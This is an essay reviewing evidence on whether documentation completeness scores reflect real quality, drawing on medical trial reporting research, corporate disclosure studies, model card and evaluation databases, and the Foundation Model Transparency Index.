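Investigators who didn't report concealment had nearly always done it, but those who didn't report blinding patients usually hadn't blinded them. One likely reason is that readers expect to hear about patient blinding, so a team that managed it would mention it. A scorer who gives zero for every omission is therefore right about four times in five on patient blinding and almost never on concealment.

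The authors' answers are weaker evidence than a protocol because investigators have an obvious reason to say they used a well-known safeguard. Higgins and colleagues suspected that this had affected a similar survey. Even allowing generously for false answers, investigators would still have used many safeguards that they did not report. If a third of the authors who claimed concealment were wrong, nearly two-thirds of the papers that did not mention it would still describe trials that had it.

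### Reporting scores and trial methods

Unlike those two studies, *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (Huwiler-Müntener et al., 2002) gave each paper a total score. It rated 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials, published from 1985 to 1997, on a 25-item scale based on the 1996 CONSORT guideline. It then divided the trials into groups with low, intermediate and high scores and compared the groups on three signs of sound method.

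| Sign of sound method | 23 low-scoring trials | 18 high-scoring trials |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate concealment | At most 1 (4%) | 8 (44%) |
| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Every patient analysed in the assigned group | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

The high-scoring trials did better on all three, but this is weak support for using a reporting score as a stand-in for quality, because the evidence about methods came from the same published reports as the scores. For 22 of the 23 low-scoring trials, concealment was "unclear", meaning that the reports didn't establish whether the investigators had concealed the allocation. Judging by the cancer trials, many of these investigators may have concealed it.

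How trials analysed their patients gives a cleaner comparison. Thirty-three trials analysed every patient in the group they were assigned to, and 14 used the weaker method of analysing patients by the treatment they received. The median reporting scores were 15.0 and 14.5, a difference well within chance. The other 13 trials presumably gave too little information to classify. So among trials whose method was clear, the reporting score did not distinguish the better method from the worse one. Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues concluded that similar reporting can hide important differences in method, and that well-conducted trials may be reported badly.

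Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what each used as evidence of conduct. Checking protocols or asking investigators can reveal good work that a paper left out. Judging conduct from the paper alone misses that work, so it will tend to make reporting and conduct look correlated. A test of a transparency index would have the same problem if it rated developers' safety practices from their model reports.

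### Claims that were not true

The trials above were mostly better than their papers suggested, but papers can also make trials look better than they were. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* examined studies described as randomised and found that only about 7% met the criteria for genuine randomisation. An earlier group had contacted the researchers behind 77 such studies and confirmed only two as properly randomised.

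Other assessments of Chinese trials had relied on the claims in the articles, and some had concluded that the number of genuine randomised trials was beginning to rise. A checklist item on whether the authors call the study randomised would have given every one of these papers a point. More careful scoring would not have helped much, since two scorers can agree perfectly that a sentence is present even if it is false. An item on how the investigators generated the random sequence is harder to satisfy falsely, but an author willing to invent a sequence can still get the point.

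A score is too low when documentation omits work that was done, and too high when it makes false claims. In the cancer trials, readers could rely on the safeguards a paper reported and would go wrong mainly by assuming that unreported safeguards had not been used. In the Chinese sample, the positive statements were unreliable. Before using a documentation score, a reader needs to know which error is more common among the organisations it covers, and the score does not show this.

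### Disclosure and the cost of capital

Company annual reports allow a different test. If fuller disclosure gives investors useful information, they should see less risk in a company's shares and accept a lower return. That required return is the company's cost of equity capital, which researchers can estimate from share prices and forecasts.

Botosan (1997), in *Disclosure Level and the Cost of Capital*, built a checklist of voluntary disclosures and scored the 1990 annual reports of 122 manufacturing firms. She compared the scores with each firm's cost of equity, adjusting for its size and how strongly its shares move with the market. Among firms that few financial analysts followed, each extra unit of score was associated with a cost of equity about 0.28 percentage points lower. Among firms with many analysts, she found no association. She suggests that analysts get information from other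 sources, so a score based only on the annual report may not capture a firm's overall openness.

A lower cost of equity is an outcome outside the document, and no AI documentation score has been shown to track an outcome of that kind. But the cost of equity measures what investors believe, not how well the company is run. The link between disclosure and a lower cost of equity could also exist because something else makes a firm both more open and less risky.

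*Voluntary disclosure, earnings quality, and cost of capital* (Francis, Nanda and Olsson, 2008) tested one such explanation. Francis and colleagues scored the annual filings of 677 firms for fiscal 2001 and measured the firms' earnings quality, meaning how precisely reported profits convey a firm's performance. Firms with better earnings quality disclosed more. Firms that disclosed more also had a lower cost of capital, as Botosan had found, but when Francis and colleagues controlled for earnings quality, the association became much smaller or vanished, depending on how they measured cost of capital.

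For example, suppose that disclosure has no effect on the cost of equity, that an improvement of one standard deviation in earnings quality lowers it by 84 basis points (0.84 percentage points), and that disclosure and earnings quality have a correlation of 0.3. An analyst who left out earnings quality would wrongly estimate that one standard deviation more disclosure lowers the cost by 0.3 × 84, or about 25 basis points.

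The figure of 84 comes from *A Re-Examination of the Cost of Capital Benefits from Higher-Quality Disclosures* by Heflin, Moon and Wallace (2016), who disagree with Francis and colleagues. They repeated three well-known studies that had measured disclosure by professional analysts' ratings of companies, added earnings quality to each, and still found a disclosure effect. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the annual report rating was associated with a cost of equity 77 basis points lower. This difference was almost as large as the effect of earnings quality, but the result was sensitive to how they entered the ratings in the model.

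Heflin and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the difference in measures. A checklist records which items a report contains, while analysts may also notice how the company presents them. In further tests, companies with shorter and more readable reports had a lower cost of equity, as did companies whose financial statements gave a finer breakdown. Heflin and colleagues could not fully rule out that the difference in period affected the results, because their ratings ended in 1996 and rebuilding the 2001 checklist for earlier years was impractical. If their explanation is right, investors were responding to qualities that a count of items misses, and a longer report with a higher checklist score could be less useful to them.

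Different kinds of disclosure can also have opposite associations with the same outcome. In *A Re‐examination of Disclosure Level and the Expected Cost of Equity Capital*, Botosan and Plumlee (2002) found that the cost of equity fell as annual report disclosure rose, but increased with more timely disclosures during the year. It had no association with investor relations work. They concluded that combining the types loses information. Greenland had made the same objection to quality scores in medicine.

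Francis and colleagues found that firms with better underlying information disclosed more, so a completeness score carried some information about quality, even if it added little once the quality was known. They treated this as a complication, but for AI documentation it is the most encouraging result here. It is uncertain whether the same holds for AI developers. Auditors check a listed company's accounts, and a company that publishes a careless or false figure faces consequences that have few equivalents for most items in a model report.

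### Model cards and downloads

The largest study of AI documentation, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used downloads as its outcome. It examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. On average, a model with a card had about 13 times as many downloads as one without.

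They used keywords to find out which sections each card contained. The 100 most downloaded models with cards had much fuller documentation than the rest:

| | All 32,111 cards | Top 100 by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training section | 74% | 81% |
| Evaluation section | 15% | 47% |
| Limitations section | 17% | 39% |
| Environmental impact section | 2% | 9% |
| Average length | 191 words | 521 words |

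Software can fill in a section of a model card with little care from the developer. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appear to have come straight from a tool that builds models and automatically writes part of the card. Under a checklist, those developers would get credit for a disclosure they may never have read.

Popularity could also lead to good cards, since a developer with thousands of users has more reason to write one. Liang and colleagues therefore tested whether adding detailed cards increased downloads. They selected 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or a card of at most 100 words. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card and averaging almost 600 words. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those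 of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

Results differed between the two batches. For the 16 models that got cards in the week of November 14, 2022, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 models from the week before, downloads rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), while downloads in the comparison group rose by 2.4%.

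Liang and colleagues suggest that small samples or the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Small samples are the more convincing explanation, because the holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models too. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%. Weighting the batches by their precision, as in a medical review, gives about 3%, hardly more than the comparison group's change in the first batch. Cards may attract users, but the test doesn't establish how many.

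Downloads are a weak measure of quality. The 42 models that were given cards did not themselves change, so any extra downloads came from the description. A developer could therefore gain users by documenting a poor model well. Downloads also depend on a model's age, its size and whether a popular tutorial uses it, and they don't measure whether the card was accurate or whether users were satisfied with the model.

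### Complete reports and conflicting results

A more direct check is to compare a developer's test results with those other organisations get for the same model. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database that makes this possible. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

They first checked whether anyone could rerun the tests. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside parties' results included 16.6% of the required settings, and the developers'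 included 0.0%.

Some of that difference may come from how results enter the database. Many come from evaluation software, which can record its settings automatically. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote of a long report, it may never have been copied into the database. The figures are therefore better evidence of what users of public databases can find than of what developers reported. Still, the outsiders themselves omitted five-sixths of the settings, so poor reporting is not limited to companies selling a product.

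Reuel and colleagues then compared scores from different organisations. They flagged differences of more than 5% of the metric's scale, or 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. They flagged 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results that had scores from more than one organisation. For example, three organisations reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

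The share depends heavily on which comparisons are counted. Only 1.8% of all model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of those pairs differed by more than the threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, and six were flagged. The 181 groups must therefore be a narrower selection, and they don't show that half of all published results fail when someone else checks them.

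Two organisations can report different scores without either making a mistake, because they may have used different prompts or allowed different lengths of answer. On a test with 30 questions, getting two more right is enough to cross the threshold. The database can also pair scores from different models. One of its largest gaps is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

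Suppose two organisations report GPT-5's score on MATH-500, one as 84.7% and the other as 98.9%. Both reports name the benchmark and describe the grading, prompts and settings, so both get full marks on a completeness checklist. If the settings were the same, at least one report is probably wrong, and the checklist doesn't detect the error. If the settings differed, both reports may be accurate, and readers can find that out only because the reports are complete.

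A result can also be accurate but misleading. Wan and colleagues found that no company in the 2025 Transparency Index, including IBM with its 95 points, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model's training data included the test questions, its developer could report the score correctly, let others reproduce it exactly, and still give customers the wrong idea of what the model can do.

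Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as proof of rigorous testing, which they call "safetywashing", so they give no grades or pass marks. Their own figures show that a completeness score can have little to do with anyone's conduct. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with an automatically generated description averaged 93% complete and the rest averaged 11%, mostly because a program had not yet written descriptions for the rest.

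### What thirteen companies could show

A limited search found no study that compares documentation scores for frontier models with later incidents, attempts to replicate the developer's results, or audit findings. The rank correlation of 0.79 between the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index cannot substitute for such a study, because both indexes rely partly on what companies disclose.

Incidents are an awkward outcome to compare scores against. Two items in the Transparency Index concern the reporting of security incidents and misuse, so a company that hides its incidents loses points and also appears to have had fewer of them. The index could then seem to reward dangerous companies. Wan and colleagues note that the three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. If they had fewer public scandals than companies with hundreds of millions of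 ordinary users, the reason might be their customers rather than their openness.

Even with a perfect measure of conduct, 13 companies would be a very small sample. The table gives the chance that a study of 13 companies would find a statistically significant correlation (at the 5% level) between score and conduct, for three possible true correlations. The third column shows how uncertain the estimate would be if the sample correlation equaled the true one. The figures use a standard approximation in which the uncertainty depends on 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of companies.

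| Correlation | Chance of a significant result with 13 companies | 95% confidence interval with 13 companies | Companies needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | −0.30 to 0.73 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 41% | −0.07 to 0.82 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 0.24 to 0.90 | 14 |

If the true correlation were 0.3, which is large enough to be useful to a buyer or regulator, the study would fail to detect it about five times in six. With a sample of 13, a correlation must be at least 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true correlation. An estimate of zero would be almost as uninformative, because its confidence interval would run from −0.55 to 0.55.

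Whether scores match quality is harder to test when the outcomes are rare events. Suppose that one of the 13 companies had a catastrophic failure, and that it was one of the two tied for last place. This would be weak evidence that low scores reflect poor work, because a company picked at random would be in last place 15% of the time. Pooling the three editions of the index would give 37 scores, but many belong to the same companies, and the 2025 scores are based on a different list of items.

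Researchers would learn more by studying individual tests instead of whole companies, since one developer may report dozens of tests, some thoroughly and others in a sentence. They could rerun a sample and see whether the results of well-described tests hold up more often. If 80% of the well-described results held up and 60% of the others did, researchers would need about 82 tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need somewhat more if tests from the same company tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing tests within each company would also prevent differences in companies' wealth and customers from skewing the comparison.

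Researchers cannot rerun a badly described test from its description, so they would need the developer's own records, as Soares and colleagues needed the protocols. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that kind of access. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous evaluation of a developer's systems and practices and verification of the developer's claims, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor with such access could also record which safeguards a developer had used but not reported. These records would give the first estimates of how often a checklist item is empty even though the developer used the safeguard.

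## What experiments with mandatory checklists found

Authors often leave out facts they have at hand, so just asking for them might raise a completeness score. Medical journals have tried this in several ways. They handle thousands of manuscripts, so they can choose at random which authors to ask and then compare the results.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The earlier evidence came from comparing journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. The review counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had backed the guideline in an editorial, told authors to follow it, or required a completed checklist. It compared endorsing journals with others on 27 measures: the 22 checklist items of the time, four details of blinding and a total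 score.

Articles in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, and five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. These articles were 81% more likely to explain how the investigators kept staff from foreseeing the next patient's treatment (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%), and about 60% more likely to explain how they generated the random sequence or chose the sample size. Their total scores were 0.68 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average article in an endorsing journal was more complete than about three-quarters of those elsewhere.

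None of the evaluations was an experiment. Turner and colleagues warn that reporting may have improved over time anyway, and that journals differ in other editorial policies. Endorsing journals may also attract more careful authors. The review counted both a sentence in the instructions to authors and a compulsory form as endorsement, and the reviewers could not establish which journals checked that authors complied. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (2026) notes that many endorsing journals still have no procedure for checking compliance. Three of the review's five authors disclose that they led the development of CONSORT.

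### Asking for a completed form

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, known as IICARus, tested the strictest kind of endorsement. Between March and June 2015, the team randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal told half of the authors that their manuscripts could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where each item appeared. Authors who did not reply got one more request, after which the manuscript went ahead anyway, and nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

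PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and assessors scored them without knowing which authors had been asked to complete the checklist. No manuscript satisfied all 38 parts of the guideline. The median manuscript satisfied 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. Only the reporting of the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, improved significantly, with 74% of manuscripts describing them in the checklist group and 52% in the control group.

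The form may also have had a small effect elsewhere. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 parts, lower on six and the same on three. In an unplanned analysis, the share of manuscripts that said whether the animals were randomly assigned rose from 29% to 42%, but the share reporting blinded assessment stayed at 19%. The team had designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single part, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of five percentage points. The request also slowed publication, raising the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

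Authors may also struggle to work out which items apply to them. CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, and authors may have to combine several. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested a website that merged the extensions into one list. Forty-six journals sent authors to the site when asking for revisions. The site randomly gave authors either a customised checklist to complete and submit, or only a tool for drawing the diagram of patient numbers.

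The revised manuscripts reported 51% of the selected items with the checklist and 47% without it, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The team had hoped for a 15-point difference, which lies outside that interval. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that the combined list was too long and did not explain how to satisfy each item, and that revision may be too late a stage to introduce a checklist.

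Many people also misapplied the tool. Hopewell and colleagues excluded 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials, the only kind the instructions allowed. In more than a fifth of the 197 they analysed, authors chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed. Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, call for research into improving the performance of editorial staff. Developers could make similar mistakes with STREAM, because many of its criteria apply only to certain tests.

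A journal can instead give the task to its peer reviewers. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two trials in which some reviewers received an email listing ten important and often neglected items. It asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing. In the first trial, across seven journals, the 243 published reports of trial results contained 69.3% of the items with the email and 66.6% without it. In the second, 178 published trial protocols contained 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Speich and colleagues suspect that unpaid reviewers are too busy for extra tasks and may know reporting guidelines no better than authors do.

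### Help while writing

It may be easier to include a fact in a first draft than to add it to a finished manuscript. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues tested this with 41 master's and doctoral students in Paris (*Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, 2015). Each student received the protocol of a different real trial and had four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, the screen showed the CONSORT item along with a list of the facts to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, it showed an empty box.

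Assessors then looked for facts the team had picked from each protocol beforehand. The parts written with the aid, COBWEB, averaged 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for the others, a difference of 2.1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7). Scores rose most for trial design, from 2.7 to 8.1. They did not clearly rise for blinding or outcomes, where students already scored above 6 without the aid.

Barnes and colleagues also scored the articles that the trials' investigators had published in two leading journals. Students scored about the same as the published articles without the aid and 1.7 points higher with it. However, the assessors knew which texts were published, and the aid listed much the same facts they were looking for. The students had no checklist for the parts they wrote without the aid, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the explanations and examples from that of the checklist.

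The evidence is weaker outside supervised sessions. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, recruited 130 researchers who were starting to write up their own studies. Half received a Word template that listed the guideline's items under each heading and linked to examples. The others received a link to the right guideline and a recommendation to use it. To encourage participation, the team offered everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript.

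The analysis included only 37 manuscripts. Those in the template group completely reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% in the other group, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 18.4). When Struthers and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, the difference shrank to 3.6 points. With so few manuscripts, the template could have had no effect or a large one. The researchers who finished may also have differed from the 72% who did not contribute to the result. *The PRISMATIC project* plans a similar trial for systematic reviews and will ask every participant for a manuscript after ten months, even if they have not submitted it to a journal.

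Language models may not easily replace these aids. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) cites a study in which GPT wrote abstracts from full trial reports. Readers judged GPT's abstracts easier to read than the originals, but GPT's contained much less of the information on the CONSORT checklist.

### A person who checks the text

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, ran a trial with BMJ Open, which already requires a completed CONSORT checklist. All 24 manuscripts in the trial had come with one, but before peer review they adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight core items examined.

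Blanco, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well, checked 12 of the manuscripts, chosen at random, against those eight items. He then wrote a report on each one, asking for any missing facts and giving examples of how to state them. In one request, he asked authors to say who was blinded instead of only calling the trial "double-blind". The journal's editor sent the report to the authors with the usual reviews.

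After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, and the others 5.7. Adjusted for each group's starting score, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised reached all eight items. In the other group, only one manuscript had all eight, and it had them before revision.

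The result depends partly on six manuscripts, three in each group, that the journal rejected and the authors therefore never revised. Blanco and colleagues gave each a final score of eight minus its starting score, so a manuscript that started with two items counted as having six. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported paper is a kind of success. Leaving out the rejected manuscripts raises the difference to 1.75 items. The difference would disappear if the three in the checked group had kept their starting scores and the three in the unchecked group had reached eight, but that is very unlikely because none of the revised manuscripts in the unchecked group improved to eight.

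An earlier trial, published in 2011 and led by Blanco's co-author Erik Cobo, added a review by a statistician who used reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues count both trials as showing "a strong improvement", but Blanco and colleagues describe the earlier effect as "slightly positive but smaller than hypothesised". IICARus also cites a non-randomised comparison in which reporting in the Nature journals improved relative to other journals after editors introduced a compulsory checklist and took an active part in applying it.

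### How much each approach changed

The table shows the results on a common scale of 0 to 100. The figures for IICARus, in the first row, are medians, and the rest are means.

| What the trial tested | Documents analysed | With | Without | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory checklist, unchecked | 672 | 39.5 | 36.8 | 2.7 (not given) |
| Customised checklist at revision | 197 | 51 | 47 | 4 (−2 to 10) |
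| Email to reviewers of trial results | 243 | 69.3 | 66.6 | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Email to reviewers of trial protocols | 178 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Template for authors' own use | 37 | 57 | 50 | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |
| Writing aid in a supervised session | 41 | 71 | 50 | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Expert check with specific requests | 24 | 88 | 71 | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted |

Four trials covering nearly 1,300 documents provide fairly strong evidence that a request alone changes little. None of the three published intervals extends beyond 10 points. The evidence for larger effects from writing help and expert checks is based on only 41 students and 24 manuscripts. The low end of the interval for the expert check is no higher than the apparent effect of the customised checklist.

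The trials also differ in ways that favour the expert check. The expert check covered eight items, and assessors scored those same eight, whereas assessors in IICARus scored 38 parts of a long guideline. No trial in the table compared an expert check directly with a writing aid.

A check could still plausibly work better, because an author can fill in a form without noticing that the manuscript lacks a fact, but is less likely to overlook a request that names it. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found this kind of mismatch in papers with a completed checklist. Authors had marked information such as the animals' health as "not relevant", or left it out. There were only three such papers, but the starting scores in Blanco and colleagues' trial also suggest this mismatch.

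### Better reports of the same studies

These trials measured what documents contained, and most could not have changed the research itself because it was already finished. COBWEB shows most clearly that scores can change when the research does not. Students wrote about the same trial with and without the aid, and their scores differed by two points out of ten. A developer could likewise gain points by hiring a better writer.

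The effect of a checklist request also depends on why information is missing from a paper. Authors can quickly add what their animals ate if they know it, but if they did not blind their assessors, they can only admit it or stay silent. This may be why descriptions of living conditions improved in IICARus while reports of blinding did not, although the trial has no data on what the authors had done.

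An experiment by Jones and others, described by Speich and colleagues, came closer to checking accuracy. It gave peer reviewers the main outcome each team had registered in advance, but this did not make published papers match the registered outcome more often. Blanco, like the NeurIPS checklist assistant, could check only what a manuscript claimed, not whether the investigators had done it.

A checklist could still improve conduct if researchers knew about it before they began. A team that expects to report who was blinded may decide to blind more people. To test this, a study would have to randomly assign teams to receive the checklist or not at the planning stage, then inspect their records later.

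### Applying the results to AI developers

Expert checks are more practical for frontier AI than for medicine because there are few frontier developers. Blanco took an average of 87 minutes to check each manuscript. At that rate, checking the roughly 5,000 animal studies that PLOS ONE published each year would take 7,250 hours, or about a year's work for four people. Checking one report from each of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index would take 19 hours. Model reports can be far longer than journal articles, but even ten times the effort would be manageable.

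The index team already does something similar when it shows companies their draft scores. Companies then gained almost ten points on average, which is consistent with the result of the expert check. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from naming specific gaps.

Thirteen companies are too few to divide into two groups, but researchers could randomise items instead, much as Barnes and colleagues randomised parts of a manuscript. If a team found 20 missing items for each company and sent specific requests for a random ten, it could compare 130 requested items with 130 others. If companies later disclosed 25% of the requested items and 10% of the rest, and each disclosure was independent of the others, the study would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But companies might respond to a request by also disclosing related items that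 weren't requested, which would make the effect look smaller.

Journals can refuse to publish a paper, which gives them a power over authors that an outside index lacks. In Blanco and colleagues' trial, every author whom BMJ Open invited to revise a manuscript did so on time. A developer can ignore an index and release its model. Regulators have more leverage than an index, but only over the disclosures that the law requires. IICARus also suggests that a compulsory checklist achieves little if nobody checks it against the document. In that trial, PLOS ONE let manuscripts proceed without the checklist, and 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group never had one.

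Commercial secrecy is the largest obstacle to applying these results to AI documentation. Companies sponsored only 12 of the 243 trials in Speich and colleagues' first experiment and 11 of the 178 in the second, so most authors had little commercial reason to withhold facts about their work. A specific request may prompt an AI developer to add a test setting it forgot to mention, but the trials give little reason to expect that a request would make a developer disclose the source of its training data after its lawyers have decided not to.

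## How scored organisations respond

Since the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, companies have responded to their scores by disclosing more, by rewording what they already disclose, and by declining to take part.

### New disclosures and replies to draft scores

In 2024, the index team asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14.2 of the average company's 58 points to this information. Without it, the mean score would have been about 44, compared with 37 in 2023. New disclosures therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise, although the two editions covered different sets of companies.

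Some developers disclosed substantial new information. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model the team scored. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, disclosed that it directly employed all its data workers, in Germany. Writer reported that its training ran for 74 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

Writer's figures are precise enough for readers to check. Running 1,024 chips for 74 days is about 1.8 million chip-hours, but Writer reported 910,000. The chips may have stood idle half the time, or one of the numbers may be wrong, and a customer can ask Writer which. OpenAI changed only one of its disclosures, to explain that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

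In 2025, companies had a week to make an initial reply to their draft scores, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. Wan and colleagues report that, on average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 items and gained 9.71 points, so about half the changes earned a point. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. Wan and colleagues do not say how many of these points came from new facts rather than clearer wording.

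### Openness or effort

These gains may mean that developers became more open, or only that they put more work into the index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher. The first is that a company can disclose facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the items about what went into the model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of items about the model itself and 22% of items about what happens after release. The second is that companies that would not write a report may be more secretive in general.

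Wan and colleagues tested for general secrecy with six items that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as the model's weights. The index team would have found these disclosures no matter who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

That difference is larger than it looks because every company earned two of the six points, for publishing a change log and terms of use. On the other four items, the companies without their own reports averaged 1.5 points, 58% of the 2.6 averaged by the rest. Over the whole index, they earned 46% as many points as the rest. These percentages are rough because there are so few items and companies, but they suggest that the companies that did not write reports were already less open and that the reports widened the gap.

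Effort and openness are also hard to separate because disclosure takes work. Companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing a fact. This work gives the public new information, but a low score may reflect a lack of staff time as well as secrecy.

The share of developers that wrote reports when the index team contacted them fell from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. All seven had taken part before. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to enterprises, and a third said its team was too busy. Some earlier participants may be missing because the 2025 edition excluded developers that were not companies or had released no model that year.

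A company that expects a bad score can try to avoid one by declining to take part. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025, and has no score for that year. Mistral also declined, but the index team wrote a report on it and scored it anyway.

Five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. This is plausible, but the five also have similar products, competitors and legal worries, which could produce similar scores even if none of them cared about the ranking.

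### Where points and information part

The index team considered descriptions such as "text generation" useless, so in 2025 it asked developers to list the abilities they had specifically trained for. Companies earned 89% of the points for capabilities in 2024 but 40% in 2025, when only seven of the 13 companies supplied this list. The other capability items and the set of companies also changed, so the stricter wording explains only part of the drop.

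The team made other items easier. Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics, so in the 2025 edition developers need to list only the five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. Developers also get credit for saying that they lack a fact and naming the company that holds it, such as a cloud supplier with the energy figures, so that a regulator or customer knows whom to ask.

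The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the total whether a company disclosed a figure or explained why it had none. Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four. Yet Wan and colleagues report that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and that both IBM and Writer say they lack this information because their customers run the models. Some of their nine points were probably for explaining why they had no usage data.

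An organisation's explanation has to take the right form to count. AI21 Labs wrote that its cloud suppliers had sustainability programmes, but didn't say that it lacked the energy figures. Wan and colleagues list the company among the ten that disclosed no key information on environmental impact.

One disclosure can also earn many points. The 2024 index had seven items on data labour, meaning the people who write or label training data. Three developers stated that they used no such workers from outside their own organisations. This was informative, but it was a single disclosure, and the published averages imply that it earned all three developers full marks on the topic.

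Companies can also provide useful information without earning a point. For its Llama 4 models, Meta gave the chip type, the peak power per chip and the total chip-hours (7.38 million). Multiplying peak power by chip-hours gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours, a reasonable rough estimate of the chips' energy use. But Meta did not state how many chips it used, so Wan and colleagues count its answer on hardware as a step back from 2024. They name only IBM and Writer as disclosing energy use.

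Bommasani and colleagues defend requiring explicit statements because it lets anyone rescore a company in the same way. The requirement makes the score more reliable but also a slightly worse measure of what a reader can learn.

In 2024, the companies released 233 pieces of new information but gained only about 199 points from them. Several companies, for example, gave assurances that they paid data workers more than the local minimum wage, which fell short of what the item required. The scorers also gave no points for uninformative answers. When asked who had created its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most internet users are wealthy, younger and male and live in industrialised countries, which any developer that trains on web pages could say.

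### How companies tick boxes

Box-ticking is disclosure that satisfies an item's wording but tells the reader little. It can happen when a company tailors its answer to the item. In 2025, the index team gave companies an example of an adequate answer for each item, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of these examples.

IBM's case also shows that a company can follow a template and still disclose substantive information. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. A less open company could follow the same template but omit such details, and scorers would have to detect the omissions.

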